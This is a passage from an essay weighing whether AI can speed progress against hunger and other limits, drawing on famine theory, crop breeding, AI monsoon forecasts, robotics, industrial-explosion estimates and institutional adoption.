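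Local opposition may slow the expansion. The IEA reports that communities are opposing data-centre projects as worries about energy prices and the environment grow. Wind farms and power lines often meet similar resistance, and cheaper equipment does little to win over people who don't want to live next to it.

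## Growing more food and reaching people who lack it

The world's farmers already grow enough food for everyone, yet about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were hungry in 2025, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026). The figure comes from *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World*, an annual report by five UN agencies, and covers people who don't regularly get enough energy from their food (Eco-Business, *UN report*). The share has fallen from 8.6% in 2022, but 61 million more people were hungry in 2025 than in 2019, according to *UN Hunger Report 2026* (2026), a response from IPES-Food, a panel of food experts.

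About 309 million people in Africa, or one in five, are hungry, as are about 292 million in Asia. This is the first time Africa has had the largest number, according to UN News (2026). The UN agencies warn that war, extreme weather and cuts in aid threaten further progress. They expect 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030, slightly more than they projected before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy and fertiliser prices.

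The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world's food supply provides about 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, not counting crops that go to animals, seed or fuel. People need about 2,350 on average. If each hungry person lacks 300 kilocalories a day, making up the shortfall for all of them for a year would take about 20 million tonnes of grain, less than 1% of the world's cereal harvest.

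### Why people starve when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they can't get enough food by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. A labourer who owns no land can eat only as much as a day's wage will buy. If the price of rice doubles and the wage stays the same, the labourer can buy half as much rice, even if the harvest hasn't changed.

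Sen's main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up prices, traders were hoarding rice, and other provinces had restricted exports. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while farm wages rose much less. Rural labourers and fishermen died in huge numbers. Many workers in Calcutta survived because the government and employers supplied them with cheap food.

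Critics mainly object to Sen's harvest figures. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had badly underestimated the shortage, and in 2003 the historian Mark Tauger pointed to records from rice research stations, where a fungal disease had severely cut yields in late 1942. Nobody measured the whole harvest reliably, so the size of the shortage remains uncertain. If the critics are right, Bengal is a weaker example than Sen thought, and a rice variety that resisted the fungus might have saved many lives. But Sen's argument still explains who died, and he accepted that a failed harvest can cause a famine by raising prices and leaving farmers with nothing to eat or sell.

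### What better seeds achieved

The strongest evidence that new knowledge can reduce hunger comes from the Green Revolution. In the 1960s, breeders in Mexico and the Philippines developed short varieties of wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Farmers who planted them could use much more fertiliser and harvest much more grain.

Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimate in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) that high-yielding varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the new varieties had arrived ten years later, average incomes there would have been 17% lower in 2010. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) studied 600,000 births and found that the spread of these varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%. Robert Evenson and Gollin (2003) estimated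 that food prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66% higher without the new varieties.

These are large effects for the work of a few small research teams, which fits Amodei's view that a few discoveries drive most progress. They also fit Sen's argument, because cheaper grain lets a labourer buy more of it. However, the seeds needed water and fertiliser, and the Indian government also guaranteed farmers a price for their wheat. Sub-Saharan Africa, which had less irrigation, worse roads and a wider variety of crops, gained much less.

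Africa has the most room for the second Green Revolution that Amodei hopes AI will bring. In *Can sub-Saharan Africa feed itself?* (2016), Martin van Ittersum and colleagues found that maize farmers in the countries they studied harvested about 15 to 27% of what the climate and soil would allow. Well-managed farms usually reach about 80%, so these farmers could in principle harvest three to five times as much.

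Much of this gap comes from how little farmers can spend. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa use roughly 20 kilograms of fertiliser nutrients per hectare, a small fraction of the world average. Fertiliser is expensive by the time it reaches a remote village, and a farmer who borrows to buy it can lose everything in a drought. In Kenya, Joshua Deutschmann and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a package from the charity One Acre Fund, which supplies seed and fertiliser on credit and trains farmers to use them. The package raised maize yields by about a quarter without any new invention. Better seeds would still help, especially ones that survive drought, because they would make buying fertiliser less risky. Crops such as cassava and millet, which breeders have studied much less than wheat, may benefit most from cheap research.

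### Breeding a new variety

A wheat breeder starts by crossing two parents, perhaps one with high yields and one that resists a disease. The offspring vary, and their seeds don't grow into identical plants, so the breeder lets them fertilise themselves for several generations. Each generation halves the share of genes for which a plant carries two different versions. After five generations that share is about 3% of its original level, and a farmer can rely on the seed. The breeder then compares the best lines in field trials before submitting one for official tests.

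The table gives rough times for a place with one growing season a year.

| Step | Usual time | With the best tools | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose parents and cross them | 1 year | 3 months | Speed breeding |
| Inbreed the offspring | 5 years | 1 year | Speed breeding |
| First field trials | 2 years | 1 year | Genome prediction |
| Trials in many places | 2 years | 2 years | Nothing yet |
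| Official tests and approval | 2 years | 2 years | Different rules |
| Total | 12 years | 6¼ years | |

Speed breeding makes plants flower sooner by growing them indoors under lamps that are lit for about 22 hours a day. Amy Watson and colleagues (2018) grew up to six generations of wheat a year this way. The method needs lamps and space but little extra thinking. Field trials are harder to shorten, because breeders want to know how a variety copes with both dry and wet years. Growing it in more places can replace some of those seasons, but not all. Officials can also shorten trials by accepting more risk. The International Rice Research Institute released IR8, the most famous rice of the Green Revolution, in 1966, four years after its breeders made the cross, although it was vulnerable to diseases and many people disliked the taste.

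AI can contribute most through genome prediction. Breeders grow a few thousand plants, measure their yields and read their DNA. A model learns which genetic differences go with higher yields, then predicts the yields of seedlings that nobody has grown in a field. Breeders can cross the most promising seedlings straight away. A standard formula shows why this matters:

improvement per year = i × r × σ / L

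Here i measures how strictly the breeder selects, r is the correlation between predicted and true quality, σ is the amount of useful genetic variation, and L is the number of years from one round of crosses to the next. If field trials give an r of 0.7 but take five years, and genome prediction gives an r of 0.5 but takes one year, then with the same selection and variation, genome prediction improves the crop about 3.6 times as fast despite being less accurate.

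Dairy farming has already tested this idea. Breeders used to judge a bull by waiting for his daughters to produce milk. Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that after American breeders began using genome prediction, the typical age of the bulls that fathered the next generation of bulls fell from about seven years to under two and a half. Milk yield improved 50 to 100% faster, and traits that are harder to breed for, such as fertility, improved three to four times as fast. This is a strong example of prediction replacing a slow biological test. But breeders trained the models on decades of milk records, and they have to keep collecting new ones because predictions get worse as the animals become less like those in the old data.

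Gene editing saves time in a different way, by changing a particular gene in a variety that farmers already like. In May 2025 India announced two edited rice varieties that researchers had been working on since 2018. Officials said one of them yielded 19% more than its parent. Yield usually depends on hundreds of genes with small effects, so breeders can't raise it much without knowing which edits to combine. AI could help a great deal in finding those combinations, given enough field data.

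Farmers also need seed. Wheat returns roughly 40 kilograms for each kilogram sown. Starting from 10 kilograms, a company needs five harvests to produce enough seed to plant a million hectares, though it can start multiplying the seed before the trials end. Approval of genetically modified crops can take much longer than two years. Researchers published the first version of Golden Rice, which provides vitamin A, in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers to grow in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

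### A month's warning of the monsoon

Better weather forecasts can help farmers make good use of the seeds and land they already have. Most Indian farmers without irrigation sow around the start of the monsoon. If they sow too early, the seeds may die in a dry spell, and if they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. They also have to decide in advance how much land to rent and what to plant.

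Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested whether an early forecast helps with these decisions. They worked with about five farmers in each of 250 villages in Telangana, India. Some of the farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others did. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast and another 100 to receive nothing, and offered insurance in the other 50. The forecast came from a German climate institute about 40 days before the monsoon. When its developers tested the method on fifty years of past weather, it was right about 73% of the time.

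In the year of the trial, the forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. Farmers who had expected late rain got good news, and they planted 21% more land and spent 31% more on the season than similar farmers without the forecast. Farmers who had expected early rain got bad news and planted 22% less. Across all the farmers, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7%.

That is a large benefit for a piece of information, but the estimate is imprecise. If forecasts had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about once in 25 trials. Floods also hit many of the villages in July, and the farmers who had planted more didn't earn clearly higher profits.

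Other trials have had broadly similar results. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that farmers changed their behaviour in five of six randomised trials, and that four trials found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. In the trial where behaviour didn't change, farmers were getting up to a hundred messages a month about prices, crops and weather, and may have overlooked the forecasts.

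In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. To choose a method, researchers tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoons, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. They combined the two best models, from Google and the European weather centre, with Indian rainfall records. The project relied heavily on earlier work by others. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) credits Google and the European centre with making their models public, and the Indian weather service with publishing 125 years of rain-gauge data.

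That year was a good test of the forecasts because the monsoon reached southern India unusually early, by 24 May, and then stopped moving north for almost three weeks. Farmers who followed news of its arrival might have sown just before a dry spell. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) shows that both AI models predicted the pause three to four weeks ahead.

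The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total. Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helps run the Chicago forecasting initiative, says it probably earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar spent. He also sits on the board of PxD, the charity that designed the messages, so he has a stake in its success. But his estimate requires an average gain of $2.70 per farmer, less than the smallest gain in the four trials.

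The evidence from the 2025 programme itself is weaker. In phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). The surveys had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many would have done so without the forecast. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised study of about 2,000 farmers in the state of Odisha. The study compares farmers who got voice calls and texts with farmers who got only texts, so it can't show how much either group gained from having a forecast.

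Governments are already expanding the use of AI forecasts. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). PxD's *2025 annual impact report* sets a goal of reaching more than 50 million farmers in India and Ethiopia in 2026. According to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, Google's model should be in use in 30 countries within two years.

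Forecasts also cannot prevent a shortage of rain like the one in 2026. June rainfall in India was 33% below normal that year, and by 8 July farmers had sown about 35 million hectares, 9 million fewer than a year earlier, according to *El Nino* (2026). The government advised them to switch to fast-growing crops such as maize and millet. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) points out that small farmers also had little irrigation and poor local advice. Better software could improve the advice, but someone would still have to build irrigation systems.

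### War and cuts in aid

Since 2024, the IPC, the system that UN agencies and charities use to classify food crises, has confirmed famine in parts of Sudan and in Gaza. A paramilitary force besieged the Sudanese city of El Fasher for more than 500 days and kept most food out. Israel let no food into Gaza for about eleven weeks in early 2025, while the World Food Programme had more than 100,000 tonnes of it waiting in the region. A better crop or a more accurate forecast would not have fed many people in either place.

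Sen's theory doesn't fully cover such famines, because it concerns the legal ways people get food and, as he acknowledged, leaves out looting. Alex de Waal, who studies famines, argues in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that modern famines are mostly political acts, which governments and armies commit on purpose or allow to happen.

Aid agencies also have much less money. The World Food Programme expected to receive about $6.4 billion in 2025, 40% less than the year before. Action Against Hunger told Nutrition Insight (*SOFI 2026*, 2026) that cuts had forced it to reduce its staff by more than 60% and scale back over 40% of its nutrition sites. Even forecasting hunger, which is mostly intellectual work, depends on political support. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, its famine warning service went offline for months.

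### How much hunger technology could reach

The *Global Report on Food Crises* counted 295 million people in acute hunger in 2024 and named conflict as the main cause for about 140 million of them. If all 140 million were also among the 645 million people the UN counts as hungry, conflict would account for just over a fifth of the world's hunger. This is a rough estimate, because the two counts measure different things and wars also make neighbouring countries poorer. But it suggests that better technology could eventually help perhaps three-quarters of hungry people. Far fewer would benefit within ten years, because most are too poor to buy the technology that already exists.

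Cheaper food would reach the most people, but better farming may lower prices less than expected. WHO reports that 70 to 75% of what consumers pay covers costs after the food leaves the farm, such as processing and transport. If AI halved the cost of growing food and shops passed on all of the saving, prices would fall by about 12 to 15%. SDG2 Advocacy Hub's *Global hunger declined and high food price inflation* (2025) reports that a 10% rise in food prices increases food insecurity by 3.5%. If falling prices reduce food insecurity at the same rate, it would drop by 4 to 5%. Food insecurity is a broader measure than hunger and covers about 2.1 billion people, so roughly 100 million would benefit. The gain could be larger for the poorest, who buy mostly unprocessed grain. AI could also make transport and storage cheaper.

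Higher incomes would probably do more in the long run. Many hungry people are small farmers, who earn less when crop prices fall unless their harvests grow enough to make up for it. The Green Revolution raised incomes partly because people could leave farming for better-paid work. Amodei gives the example of mobile phones, which spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa because people wanted to buy them. A good seed could spread the same way, but a farmer also needs fertiliser every season and a road to get the extra grain to market, so incomes are likely to rise more slowly than phone ownership did.

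Better-targeted aid could work soonest. In Togo, the government used machine learning during the pandemic to find poor people from satellite images and phone records, then sent them cash by phone. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this approach missed 4 to 21% fewer intended recipients than the geographic methods the government had considered. A full household register would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. In Bangladesh in 2020, the World Food Programme used a flood forecast to send families about $50 each before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these families were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood than similar families who received nothing.

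## Whether AI can remove the limits it meets

Amodei's last reply to the sceptics is that AI will find ways round more and more of its limits. Robots might take over work that now needs human hands, and automated factories might build more laboratories and power lines. Institutions might change their rules, and better methods might shorten some of the waiting. If these limits ease at all, they will probably ease at very different speeds.

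### Hands

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot had sorted car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. It ran Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company didn't say how many attempts the figure covers or how fast the line was running.

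If a laboratory robot succeeds at each step of a 50-step experiment 96% of the time, it completes every step successfully in only 13% of attempts. A second try at each failed step would raise that to 92%, but only if the robot notices the failure and the failure does no damage. The robot could try again after dropping a bracket, for example, but not after contaminating a dish of cells.

Robots are improving quickly, though. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist who devised a list of hard everyday tasks says he badly underestimated what was possible. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both with cameras alone. A person typically guides the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times before it can do the task unaided. That much training is reasonable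 for a car factory, but less so for a laboratory that changes its procedures every month. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that robots running Google DeepMind's July 2026 model were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, and much laboratory work is fiddly.

General-purpose language models can control robots too, but less reliably. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, reported in November 2026 that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller trained for movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, adds that the models are slow to produce each command. This delay matters a great deal on a building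 site, where a load can slip before the next command arrives, though hardly at all for a reaction that runs overnight.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that robots are limited by a lack of skilled control, which better AI could supply, rather than by their hardware. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. This is a good reason to expect the shortage of physical labor to ease eventually.

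The robots also have to be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If robots became capable enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China (six to nine at the fastest) and two years or more in most Western countries. Precision gears for the joints would probably run short first.

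A robot that works day and night works about as many hours as four people, so 3 million robots could match 12 million workers. The world has roughly 10 million researchers but more than 200 million construction workers. If robots could do the work well enough, laboratories could have all the robot workers they need years before building sites do.

### Factories that build factories

In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran out of people to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capable robots would remove this limit, because factories could make robots and robots could build more factories, mines and power plants. They call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, estimated in 2025 that fully automated factories could at first double their output about once a year.

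Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. From these he calculated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all the output went into building more machines. If the growth rate is g, then

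doubling time in years = 0.693 / g

The table shows his results for factories that run around the clock with realistic stoppages. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| What the estimate allows for | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computer chips | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
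| Time to build and install things | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming almost half the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of construction, machinery and metals. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects overall output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. That would transform the prospects for clean power, since a single transmission line can now take longer than that to build. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows for production methods designed around robots and puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

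All of this assumes AI that can do any work a person can, and Binder says current systems aren't close. Solving mathematics and software would meet only a small part of that assumption. Moorhouse (2026) is an interview with Binder, and someone who shared it on an online forum commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is, which seems right.

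Mining could slow the growth. S&P Global reports that mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years to develop. It also quotes an analyst's estimate that 10 billion humanoid robots, the number Elon Musk has projected for 2040, would need more than 100 times the world's current annual production of the strongest magnets and about four times its annual copper production. By the same figures, 10 million robots would need only about a tenth of a year's magnets and less than 1% of a year's copper, so minerals would not be a problem for the first few million.

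Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow the whole economy. This addresses the cost of mining better than the delay, because his calculation assumes that money spent on buildings and other structures sits idle for six months on average, and a new mine ties up money for much longer. However, most of a mine's lead time goes on exploration, studies and permits, and construction usually takes less than three years. Even when Binder raises the average wait for all structures to two years, the doubling time is only about a year and a half.

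Energy is a more serious constraint, because building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months, not counting construction delays. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that his four hours of battery storage would not provide reliable power, and Binder agreed. Another reader thought advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, which Binder doubts but has not studied in detail. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect electrical equipment and mineral processing to limit data centres more than chips do.

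Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that people freed from other work could do them. If only one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But retraining takes time. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, and Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away* (2026) that the boom in data centres already faces a shortage of electricians and power-line workers.

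The Second World War shows how fast industry can grow when governments give it priority. By Denain and Rivière's figures, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. But the country took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. It therefore seems that a shortage of physical capital can be overcome within years once labour is plentiful, though building a new industry takes longer than expanding an existing one.

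### How fast organisations change

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how people work so that the products become useful. AI might speed up the first two a lot, but they argue that the last can go only as fast as people and organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little for almost 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings, production lines and jobs before electric motors made much difference.

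They expect people to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital learns where a tool fails partly by using it, so it has to start with a few patients and expand as it gains confidence. This is true even of a more capable tool, because the hospital still has to find out that it is more capable.

Binder objects that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a version of this objection. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for computers after three years. But computers were expensive, and people were using AI for only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours. Those figures date from 2024, and use at work has surely grown since, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

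Binder also argues that competition would make caution hard to sustain, because if a state banned robots, companies would build their factories in neighboring states. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that reckless companies often lose out to their competitors. Uber and Cruise left the self-driving car business after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Both arguments could be right, since a company can move a factory to a more permissive state, but a hospital has to treat the patients nearby.

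The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do practically everything people can, and that AI this capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

Institutions sometimes change very fast. The US government relaxed its payment rules for remote medical appointments in March 2020, and Medicare patients had about 53 million of them that year, up from 840,000 in 2019. Germany passed a law to speed up the construction of gas terminals in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and opened the first one that December. In under two years, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to writing less than a tenth by hand, though few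 organisations know AI as well or can undo their mistakes as easily.

In the two government cases, the technology already worked and everyone could see the harm of delay. Some delays remain even in emergencies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the FDA held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Cancer and hunger kill more people than most emergencies do, but because the deaths come steadily, they rarely prompt governments to suspend their usual rules.

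The preprint server arXiv is a small example of what happens when AI output grows faster than people can review it. Scientists post papers there before journal review, and moderators check that each one belongs. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, presumably because most people had never posted more than two a month. AI could do some of the moderating, but arXiv responded first by limiting submissions. Hospitals, funders and regulators may well do the same if AI leads to more proposals than they can judge.

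### What has to happen in order

A laboratory with unlimited money, robots and permission would still have to wait for slow outcomes and for experiments that depend on earlier ones. Running experiments in parallel can shorten a sequence, but it requires more experiments. Suppose a biologist needs five yes-or-no experiments, each lasting six months, and each result decides which experiment comes next. Done in order, they take two and a half years. If the biologist instead starts every experiment that might be needed (one first experiment, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on), the answer arrives in six months but requires 31 experiments. A sequence of ten would require 1,023. AI that predicted results well could reduce these numbers by identifying experiments that are unlikely to be needed. The method fails if a later experiment needs something an earlier one produces,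 or if nobody can describe the later experiment in advance.

When an outcome takes decades to appear, the main hope for faster results is a surrogate endpoint, such as a protein in the blood that predicts dementia. But checking a twenty-year prediction takes twenty years unless old records exist. UK Biobank collected blood and other data from about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and has tracked their health ever since, so an AI system can test a new surrogate today against well over a decade of outcomes. This is a strong argument for starting more such studies now, even before anyone knows what AI will look for in the data.

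### Public money for the bottlenecks

Governments have started to pay for some of this. The most ambitious programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years by connecting AI to the Department of Energy's supercomputers, data and laboratories.

| Programme | Money | What it should provide |
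|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, US Department of Energy | More than $320 million announced in December 2025, and $293 million offered in March 2026 | Computing, data, AI models and automated experiments |
| Programmable cloud laboratories, US National Science Foundation | Up to $100 million | Automated labs that scientists can use remotely |
| AI for Science Strategy, UK | Up to £137 million | Computing, data and automated labs |
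| OpenBind, UK | Up to £8 million | Measurements of how drug molecules attach to proteins |
| RAISE, European Union | €107 million for a pilot | Computing, data and support for scientists |

In December 2025 a national laboratory in Washington state unveiled some of this equipment, an automated system built by Ginkgo for studying microbes that live without oxygen. The funding in the two Genesis announcements totals about half the cost of the trials behind one approved drug, though this leaves out the laboratories and supercomputers that the programme uses and taxpayers have already funded. These programmes mostly pay for computing, data and laboratory work, and do little about trials or construction.

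Changes to rules may matter more than these sums. Deloitte's *Mining and metals industry outlook* reports that the US Department of the Interior wants to cut full environmental reviews for some projects from nearly two years to about 28 days. If the change survives court challenges, it would save more time than faster paperwork alone, but a mine would still need years of exploration and construction.

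### Five years or thirty

Optimists and sceptics are often talking about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades. Binder says a few years of slow adoption would be "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A delay of a few years would still matter to people who already have cancer.

A sceptic and an optimist could share the same forecast and differ only in the period they consider. Suppose AI doubles the pace of medical research at once, and better robots, laboratories and rules double it again every five years. The first five years would bring as much progress as ten years at the old pace, and the first thirty would bring as much as 630.

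But they might also disagree about whether the doubling can continue. Suppose trials and other unavoidable waiting keep research from ever exceeding four times its original speed. Thirty years would then bring 110 years of progress instead of 630. The two cases are identical for the first ten years, so even a decade of good data on the pace of research wouldn't show which was right.
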